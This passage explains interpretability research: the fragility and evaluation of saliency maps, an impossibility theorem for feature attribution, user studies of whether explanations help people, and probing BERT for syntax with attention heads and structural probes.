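It is less obvious whether the saliency method is at fault. The earlier example of a network that returns the smaller of two inputs shows why. For the inputs 1.00 and 1.01, the output is 1.00 and only the first input has a nonzero gradient. For 1.01 and 1.00, the output is the same, but only the second input does. The tiny change reverses the map, yet both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar account of real networks, which are made of many nearly flat pieces that meet at sharp corners. A small step across a corner changes the gradient. A map may therefore be accurate for one image and still be a poor guide to how the network treats images of that kind.

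Dombrowski and colleagues made this precise. Take all the images for which the network gives one particular output. They form a surface, and the gradient points straight out of it. If the surface curves sharply, a short walk along it can turn the gradient a long way while the output stays fixed. The proposed remedy replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

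A small β rounds off the corners, and the paper proves that the maximum change in the gradient's direction over a given distance along the surface is proportional to β. In the experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took more computation. However, lowering β means the analyst is explaining a smoothed copy of the network, while the original still makes the decisions.

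### Removing the important pixels

If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels a network relies on, deleting them should lower the network's accuracy more than deleting others. The blurring test was one way to check this. But a photograph full of blurred or grey patches is unlike the images the network was trained on, so accuracy may fall because the photograph is unfamiliar rather than because it lost important pixels.

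Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used a saliency method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, and replaced the top-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the average colour. Then they trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Since the new network has been trained on images with grey patches, poor performance probably means that the missing pixels contained useful information.

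The comparison with random deletion shows why retraining matters. When 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture were removed at random, a retrained network still classified about 64% of the test images correctly, compared with about 77% when the pictures were intact. Removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of it, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that uses their variance, did clearly better than random selection.

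ROAR doesn't quite measure what the original network relies on, because it tests a retrained network instead of the one that produced the maps. For the earlier classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a perfect map would mark the tag. If the tag were deleted from every picture, a retrained network might learn to recognise actual horses with hardly any loss of accuracy, and ROAR would then give the perfect map a bad score. The deletions can also reveal the class. If a method marks the whole horse, deleting the marked pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole in every horse picture, and a new network can learn to recognise the hole.

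Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune the existing network on images with randomly chosen parts missing, so it learns to handle gaps without learning anything from a particular saliency method. They then delete only a random selection of the pixels that the saliency method ranks highly, so the test images stay similar to the fine-tuning images. To check the procedure, they degraded an explanation method in stages, which meant they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking more reliably than earlier measures. Fine-tuning still changes the network somewhat, but much less than retraining it from scratch.

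### The impossibility theorem

None of these experiments shows that a better method would fail too. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no improvement can remove a certain kind of failure from a large family of methods.

The theorem concerns someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the network would respond if the feature changed a little. Three networks with a single input x show the problem. In each case the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2:

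| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | If x rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Output is x up to 1, then stays at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| Output is 2x up to 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Any method that satisfies completeness must give x an attribution of 1 in every row, because x is the only input that can account for the rise in output. The user therefore can't tell from the attribution whether raising x would help, hurt or do nothing.

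The general theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity extends the problem to many features, because a model can add together curves like these, one for each feature. The theorem also assumes that the network could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions that can bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this condition.

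Suppose the user adopts some rule for turning attributions into a verdict, such as "if the attribution is positive, raising the feature raises the score". Its sensitivity is how often it says "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is how often it says "does not raise" when that is true. In the worst case,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No rule can do better, because it receives identical information from each network in the table. The paper applies the result to finding features that a model should not be using and to advising people how to get a different decision. Our loan applicant might see a large positive attribution for income and still not know whether earning more would raise her score.

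The proof shows what can happen, but attributions may be more reliable for a particular trained network. If the bank's model is a plain weighted sum, for example, the class of possible functions is no longer rich, and the attributions are informative. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness. In the table, the gradients of the three networks at 2 are 0.5, 0 and −1. Each correctly predicts the effect of a small change in the input, though not of a large one. Integrated gradients and SHAP still divide up the difference in output as their axioms require.

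Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly. Someone who suspects that the network relies on the copyright tag can cover it in a few hundred horse photographs, paste it onto photographs of other animals, and count how often the network's answer changes. The result is easier to interpret than a heat map, but someone has to think of the tag first, and a saliency map can help suggest it.

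## Do explanations help users and developers?

An explanation can match what a network computes and still be useless to the person reading it. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to compare people who have them with people who don't. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized the field for mostly relying on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation.

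The most demanding method is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do their real work with the system. If a hospital wants explanations that help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should measure how well the doctors diagnose it. They should also test explanations written by people, to get an idea of how much a good explanation can help.

Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people, so it is cheaper and can include more participants. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Participants may also choose the better of two explanations, as people did in the survey by Krishna and colleagues. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard such a choice as a basic test of whether an explanation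 looks reasonable.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers choose a measurable property, such as the number of rules in a list, as a proxy for how easy a model is to understand. The proxy is only as good as the earlier evidence that people understand shorter lists better. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, uses the same term for tests of how accurately an explanation reflects the model, rather than how easy the model is to understand. It also reports that NLP researchers rarely carry out application-grounded evaluations, because each one takes a long time and applies to only one use.

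### What people accept as an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed social science research on explanation and picked out four findings that he thought most AI researchers had missed.

People ask contrastive questions. When our loan applicant asks why the bank refused her, she means why it refused her rather than approving her. A counterfactual answers this more directly than her SHAP values did. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and his co-authors saw this as an opportunity, because answering a contrastive question requires knowing only what separates the two cases, which is often easier than finding every cause of the decision.

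People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are biased in which causes they choose to mention. They find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, so telling the applicant that the bank refuses most people like her would not satisfy her unless the bank also said why such loans go wrong. Finally, explanation is social, part of a conversation in which the explainer takes account of what the listener already seems to believe. Unlike a heat map, MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands allowed a simple conversation of this kind.

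Miller's findings are a better guide to whether people will find an explanation plausible than to whether it is faithful to the model. If a network combines 40 features in a complicated way, an explanation that names one cause may satisfy an applicant more than a fuller one would, but describe the network less accurately. Designers who follow his advice still need to test whether their explanations help people do anything better.

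### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with help from a linear regression model. Everyone who had this help saw the same predictions, but some also saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw a black box. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

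For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

where m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction and uₐ is her own estimate of the price. If she guesses that the model will say $1.2 million, it says $1.0 million, and she then settles on $1.1 million, her simulation error is $200,000 and her deviation is $100,000.

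People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how few bedrooms it had. Participants who could see this coefficient had the information to spot the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who saw a black box. The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

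Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared among participants who read a note pointing out that certain apartments were unusual.

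A linear regression is the kind of inherently interpretable model Rudin argues for, and its coefficients are a perfectly faithful explanation, yet people who were shown them were less likely to catch one serious mistake. The experiment doesn't refute her argument, since lay people pricing a dozen apartments are not much like the doctors who studied the pneumonia model's graphs. But it does suggest that a readable model protects people only if somebody with time and relevant knowledge looks for mistakes.

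Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations of neural networks help people predict the networks' outputs. They collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. The students studied some examples, predicted the network's output on new ones, studied the original examples again with explanations, and predicted again. In a separate test, they predicted how the network would respond to an edited version of an input.

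The design removed several ways of getting a high score without understanding the network. The students had to predict the network's output on different examples from the ones explained to them, because a LIME explanation includes that output. The researchers also balanced the cases that the network got right and wrong, so a student could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

On the personal records, the students were right about 71% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine, but it raised accuracy on film reviews by only one point. The only other clear gain, of 9.5 points on edited inputs, came from a network designed to classify each case by its similarity to stored examples. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, some with overlapping data, and two were statistically significant at the 5% level.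 Chance alone would produce about one such result if no method worked, so both gains need to be replicated. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods might have helped by several points without the study detecting it.

The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four explanation methods, though it did not clearly improve their predictions on either kind of data. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped with edited inputs.

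### Better decisions, or more agreement?

A loan officer needs to know when to follow the network's score. She doesn't need to predict it, because it is already on her screen. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines overreliance as following incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A good explanation should reduce both.

Many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than when it assisted people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that persuaded participants to agree with the AI would therefore have improved their results.

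Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations on cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as coloured highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the answer and confidence.

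The overall score concealed two effects that nearly cancelled out. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 reviews, each either positive or negative:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 5 | 9 |
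| Correct final answers | 87 | 87 |
| Times the person agreed with the AI | 77 | 85 |

In one study, explanations made people agree with the AI more often without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers tried to prevent this by also explaining the alternative answer when the AI had low confidence. There were hints that people then agreed with the AI more selectively, but their final answers did not improve significantly.

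The largest recent synthesis of such experiments suggests that this result is typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, such as genuine or fake. People who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had AI advice alone, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time.

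Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations appeared to add 0.28 standard deviations to accuracy in high-risk studies, but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The analysis measured only accuracy, so it can't rule out other benefits, such as faster decisions.

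Explanations may help under some conditions, such as when people get feedback, even if they don't help on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse, with or without explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one gave participants about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without telling them the correct answers. Only ten studies gave any such feedback.

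When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With feedback as well, they scored 0.30 above, but that figure comes from 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. A benefit from feedback would make sense, because someone who learns the right answer after each case can discover which explanations tend to accompany bad advice.

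If feedback is what's missing, it is hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

An explanation also has to tell people something they can't easily see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information beyond what people already had. For example, people reading a beer review can see the word "awful" without a highlight. They perform close to chance at spotting fake reviews, so they have more to learn from the words the AI picked out. This fits DARPA's finding that explanations improved performance only on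 sufficiently hard tasks.

### Finding faults in a model

Developers use explanations differently, because they can repair a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. In the best-known demonstration, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

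Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, which marked the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations. The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had marked it.

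The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is stronger evidence, because nobody had planted the fault. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The classifier was an older type of image-recognition system, not a deep neural network. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data carried a photographer's tag near the bottom edge. The researchers made a map for each picture with layer-wise relevance propagation and used a program to group similar maps. The maps in some groups highlighted the horse and rider, and those in others highlighted the corner with the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the car as a horse.

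With the maps grouped, nobody had to suspect the tag in advance or inspect thousands of pictures one by one. Pasting the tag onto the car was then the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether such successes are typical. They planted misleading signals in training images, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and checked that the trained networks depended on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the problem to someone who did not know what to look for: feature attributions, methods that test a network for a concept chosen by the user, and methods that find the training images that most influenced a prediction.

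All three approaches were ineffective when the user did not already know about the signal, especially if it was something like the blur. A heat map can mark the background, but it can't show whether the network is responding to the blur or to the grass. LIME had the same problem with the sepia photographs. Feature attributions also gave false alarms, suggesting that a network depended on a planted signal when it did not. A developer who trusted them might waste time fixing a network that had nothing wrong with it.

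These cases suggest that explanations can expose a fault confined to one visible part of the image, if the developer recognises that part as irrelevant. They are much less useful for a fault spread across the whole image.

Developers can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with SHAP plots or with an additive model of the kind that exposed the asthma problem. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as missing ages filled in with a single value. They then surveyed 197 data scientists. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some took a tool's polish and public availability as a reason to believe its output. Rich Caruana, a proponent of readable models who led the later work on the pneumonia data, co-wrote the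 study.

### How an unfaithful explanation can do well

User studies can't replace tests of faithfulness, because an explanation may help people for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Suppose a bank's network decides 90 of 100 loan applications correctly and refuses the other ten, all from good applicants, because of their postcode. Someone who has never examined the network writes sensible explanations about income and debt. If participants learn enough about lending from these explanations to make the correct decision every time, they will predict the network's output in 90 of the 100 cases. This would count as a success in a forward simulation study, although the explanations never mention the postcode.

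*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that uses a language model in place of human participants, warns of this problem. It explains the answers that the model being studied gives to one set of questions, then tests predictions on noticeably different questions, where general knowledge of the earlier answers helps less. Hase and Bansal's balancing is another partial remedy. If the network is wrong in half of the test cases, a participant who only knows the correct answers will predict its output half the time, no better than guessing.

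Studies of joint decisions are even less informative about faithfulness, because a true and relevant remark about a case can help someone decide correctly even if the AI ignored it. Some of the explanations that Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested came from human experts, who were justifying an answer rather than describing the AI's calculation. That is reasonable if the only aim is to answer more questions correctly. But an inspector looking for the postcode rule needs to know what the network did, and a true remark about income would mislead her.

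To test whether an explanation method could help the inspector, researchers would have to plant the postcode rule without telling the participants about it, then count how many found it.

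## How did researchers look for grammar inside BERT?

Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of English without telling it which words were nouns or verbs. Linguists and engineers wanted to know whether a network trained this way learns syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about one way to test this, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef had run out, not the store. A network that connects "was" with "chef" should be better at predicting the surrounding text, so training it to predict text could lead it to learn syntax.

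Linguists often draw such connections as a dependency tree, in which every word except one hangs from another word, its parent. In "The dogs chase cats", "chase" is at the top, "dogs" and "cats" hang from it, and "the" hangs from "dogs". In the tree for the sentence about the chef, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store", the word right before "was", is four steps away.

### How BERT works

BERT is a transformer, a network that gives every token in a text a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. BERT-base has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, while BERT-large has 24 layers and uses 1,024. At first, a token's vector mostly reflects which token it is and its position in the text. Each layer then adds information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".

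Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. BERT-base has 12 attention heads in each layer, or 144 in total. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter ones, called the query q, the key k and the value v. It then calculates

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

The attention weight αᵢⱼ is the share of token j's value in oᵢ, the mixture of values that token i receives. Suppose the query for "was" gives 2 when multiplied by the key for "chef" and 0 when multiplied by the key for "store". If "was" attended only to these two tokens, 88% of its mixture would come from "chef" and 12% from "store", because the weights are proportional to exp(2), which is about 7.4, and exp(0), which is 1.

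During training, BERT predicts hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. It also predicts whether the second half of its input followed the first half in the original text. Any syntax BERT learns must come from these two tasks.

### Tests of subject-verb agreement

Researchers can look for syntax using only a network's outputs. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether language models that preceded BERT gave a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject than to the form that agrees with another noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is".

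Goldberg applied the test to BERT in 2019 by hiding the verb and comparing the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies of BERT, reports that BERT took agreement into account even when another clause separated the subject from the verb, and even in meaningless sentences, which a network can't get right by remembering which nouns and verbs usually go together. The smaller version of BERT, BERT-base, did better than BERT-large.

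These tests measure what BERT does with a sentence, but BERT can answer correctly by using a cruder rule than the one the linguist had in mind. For example, matching the verb to the first noun also gives the right answer in the sentence about the keys and the cabinet. The tests also can't locate the information about the subject within the network.

### Training a probe

Researchers used probes to look for that information inside the network. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, followed the usual procedure with RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and an improved training method:

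1. They took sentences in which linguists had labelled every word with one of 17 parts of speech.
2. They ran the sentences through RoBERTa and saved each word's vector from one layer, keeping RoBERTa's own weights fixed.
3. They trained a small classifier, the probe, to predict a word's label from its vector.
4. They measured the probe's accuracy on sentences it had not seen.

Suppose the vector for "dogs" is (0.2, 1.5) in "The sailor dogs the hatch", where it is a verb, and (1.4, 0.1) in "He chases the dogs", where it is a noun. A probe that subtracts the first number from the second gets 1.3 for the verb and −1.3 for the noun, so the sign distinguishes them. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and training finds the weight the probe gives each one. Safety researchers have since trained similar probes to look for signs of deception.

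Starace and colleagues' probe labelled 95.6% of words correctly. Another probe, given the vectors of a word and its parent, chose the right relation between them from 36 options in 90.9% of cases. But most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe can do well without information about the sentence. In a separate study of BERT, probes labelled 89% of words correctly from vectors that contained no context. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a baseline, and a probe may itself learn part of the task.

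### Do the layers follow a pipeline?

That 89% comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Before large neural networks, language software usually worked in stages. One program labelled the parts of speech, the next built a syntax tree, and later ones identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). The paper tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar order.

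They trained probes for eight such tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. For each task, they trained one probe on the context-free vectors (layer 0), another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Each layer ℓ then gets credit for the improvement it brings:

Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

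expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1

For example, if the score rises from 60 to 70 when layer 1 is added, to 85 with layer 2 and to 90 with layer 3, the improvements are 10, 15 and 5. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these improvements, (1 × 10 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 5) / 30, or about 1.8. The researchers also trained a single probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers, learned the weights during training, and used them to calculate the average layer.

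By both measures, the order matched that of the old software: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many early probing studies found local features in the lower layers, as researchers had already seen in image networks.

The measures pointed to different layers. In BERT-large, the biggest improvements usually came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early improvements come from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The result is therefore better evidence for the order of the tasks than for claims about specific layers, such as that BERT builds its syntax trees in layer 7.

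Individual sentences often didn't follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. Once the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, which is correct because Toronto here is a sports team. In a strict pipeline, a later stage couldn't correct an earlier one like this.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one, but the information useful for a task was spread over several layers, and different part-of-speech distinctions appeared at different depths. Rogers and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and others in which probes labelled parts of speech best from the middle layers, not the early ones. The studies used different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the conflict but also means that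 the order depends partly on what researchers choose to test.

### Attention heads that track grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT's attention weights directly. They treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a classifier, without any extra training. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. They then compared these predictions with dependency trees for sentences from the Wall Street Journal.

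The baseline was to always pick the word at a fixed distance from the given word. For direct objects, the best rule was to pick the word two places to the left, which finds the verb in "bought the car" but picks "the" in "bought the old car".

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
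| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads inflates these numbers a little, but luck can hardly explain a lead of almost 47 points on direct objects. The heads are also specialised, since none did much better than the simple rule on all relations together. In possessives such as "the dog's tail", one head consistently connected "tail" to the "'s", while linguists' trees connect it to "dog". Clark and colleagues counted the head's version as correct, and they regard such differences as a sign that BERT did not copy a human design.

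Most attention had no obvious connection to grammar. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to a special token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues calculated the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to the attention weights, much as one would for a saliency map. The gradients showed that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to this token would make little difference to the output. They suspect that a head attends to this token when its function does not apply to the current word. In the head for direct objects, for example, most words that were not nouns attended to it.

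To test how much grammar the heads capture together, the researchers trained a probe that combined all 144, weighting each head according to the words involved. It found the right parent for 77% of words, many more than the same probe found using a copy of BERT with mostly random weights.

### The structural probe

An ordinary probe recovers one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) wanted to know whether BERT's vectors contain a sentence's whole syntax tree. They looked for a way to measure the distance between two words' vectors that would match the number of steps between those words in the tree. The number of steps between every pair of words is enough to rebuild the tree, because its links join the words that are one step apart.

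BERT's vectors have to hold a lot besides syntax, so the plain distance between them is unlikely to work. The structural probe first multiplies the vectors by a matrix B, which can keep some of the information and discard the rest. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe's distance is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares.

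Suppose BERT used only four numbers per word and gave "The dogs chase cats" these vectors:

| Word | h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| cats | (0, 0, 1, 5) | (0, 0, 1) |

Here B drops the last number, which might record that dogs and cats are animals. With the original vectors, the squared distance from "dogs" to "cats" is 2, while the squared distance from "dogs" to "chase" is 1 + 25 = 26, so the two animals look like neighbours in the tree. After multiplication by B, the squared distance from "dogs" is 1 to "chase" and 2 to "cats", which matches the tree. For "the" and "cats", the difference is (1, 1, −1), so the squared distance is 3, matching the three steps from "the" to "dogs" to "chase" to "cats".

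The example also shows why it helps to square the distance. Each link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distances along a path add up. Unsquared distances can't match most trees. If "dogs" and "cats" were each 1 from "chase" and 2 from each other, "chase" would have to be at the midpoint between them. In "The dogs often chase cats", "often" would then have no possible position, because it also has to be 1 from "chase" and 2 from both nouns.

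To find B, Hewitt and Manning used sentences for which linguists had already drawn the trees and minimised

Σ_ℓ (1/|s_ℓ|²) · Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d_T is the number of steps between the two words in the linguists' tree, s_ℓ is a sentence and |s_ℓ| is its number of words. Dividing by |s_ℓ|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the sum. BERT's weights stay fixed, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

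The probe then predicts the distances between words in new sentences, and a program joins all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix so that ‖Bh‖² matched a word's depth, the number of steps from the top of the tree. In the example, the same B happens to work for both distance and depth. The depths are 2 for "the", 1 for "dogs" and "cats", and 0 for "chase", which is correctly at the top.

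They compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier language model, and with simple baselines:

| Source of the prediction | Correct links | Correct top word |
|---|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Untrained network on context-free word vectors | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained network is the fairest comparison, because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing. BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher, which is strong evidence that training put information about trees into the vectors. The information is also compact, since letting B produce more than 64 or 128 numbers per word brought no further improvement, even though each of BERT-large's vectors has 1,024.

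*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* connects this result with the agreement tests. It shows four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together each time, although it made mistakes elsewhere, such as joining "the" to a verb. Four sentences can only illustrate the idea, and they don't show whether BERT uses these distances when it predicts a word.

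*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studied the part of the vectors that B picks out, which it calls the syntactic subspace, in a model trained on many languages. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a single B could reconstruct tree distances in all the languages tested. It also reports that the choice of grammatical theory affects the result. In most languages, BERT and ELMo matched trees in the widely used Universal Dependencies format better than trees in a rival format, which treats a preposition as the parent of its noun instead of the reverse. A low score may therefore mean that the vectors contain a different tree from the one the researchers were looking for.

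### What the BERTology survey found

In 2020, Rogers and colleagues reported wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Hewitt and Manning had the most success with those layers, and in Goldberg's tests of subject-verb agreement the best layers were around the eighth and ninth. Information about simple word order was strongest in the lower layers and declined from about layer 4 of BERT-base. Studies also agreed that some attention heads specialise in particular syntactic relations, but that no single head contains a complete syntax tree.

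It was less clear how closely the syntax in BERT resembles the syntax that linguists describe. Most probes learn from trees that linguists have drawn, so they can find only the structure they are trained to find. Wu and others avoided this limitation by measuring how much each word affected BERT's prediction of another word in the same sentence. They found some syntactic structure, but it was not very similar to the linguists' trees. The choice of method could also change how models ranked. RoBERTa did worse than BERT with one way of extracting trees and better with another.

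Ettinger's results were the hardest in the survey to reconcile with the probing studies. She found that BERT's predictions stayed the same when she shuffled the words, cut sentences short or removed subjects and objects. BERT also handled negation badly. Either its knowledge of syntax is incomplete or it doesn't need that knowledge for many of its tasks. Rogers and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, because extra training in parsing had made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. It would also explain how BERT can do well in probing studies and still make the same predictions when a sentence is scrambled.

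### Probing newer models

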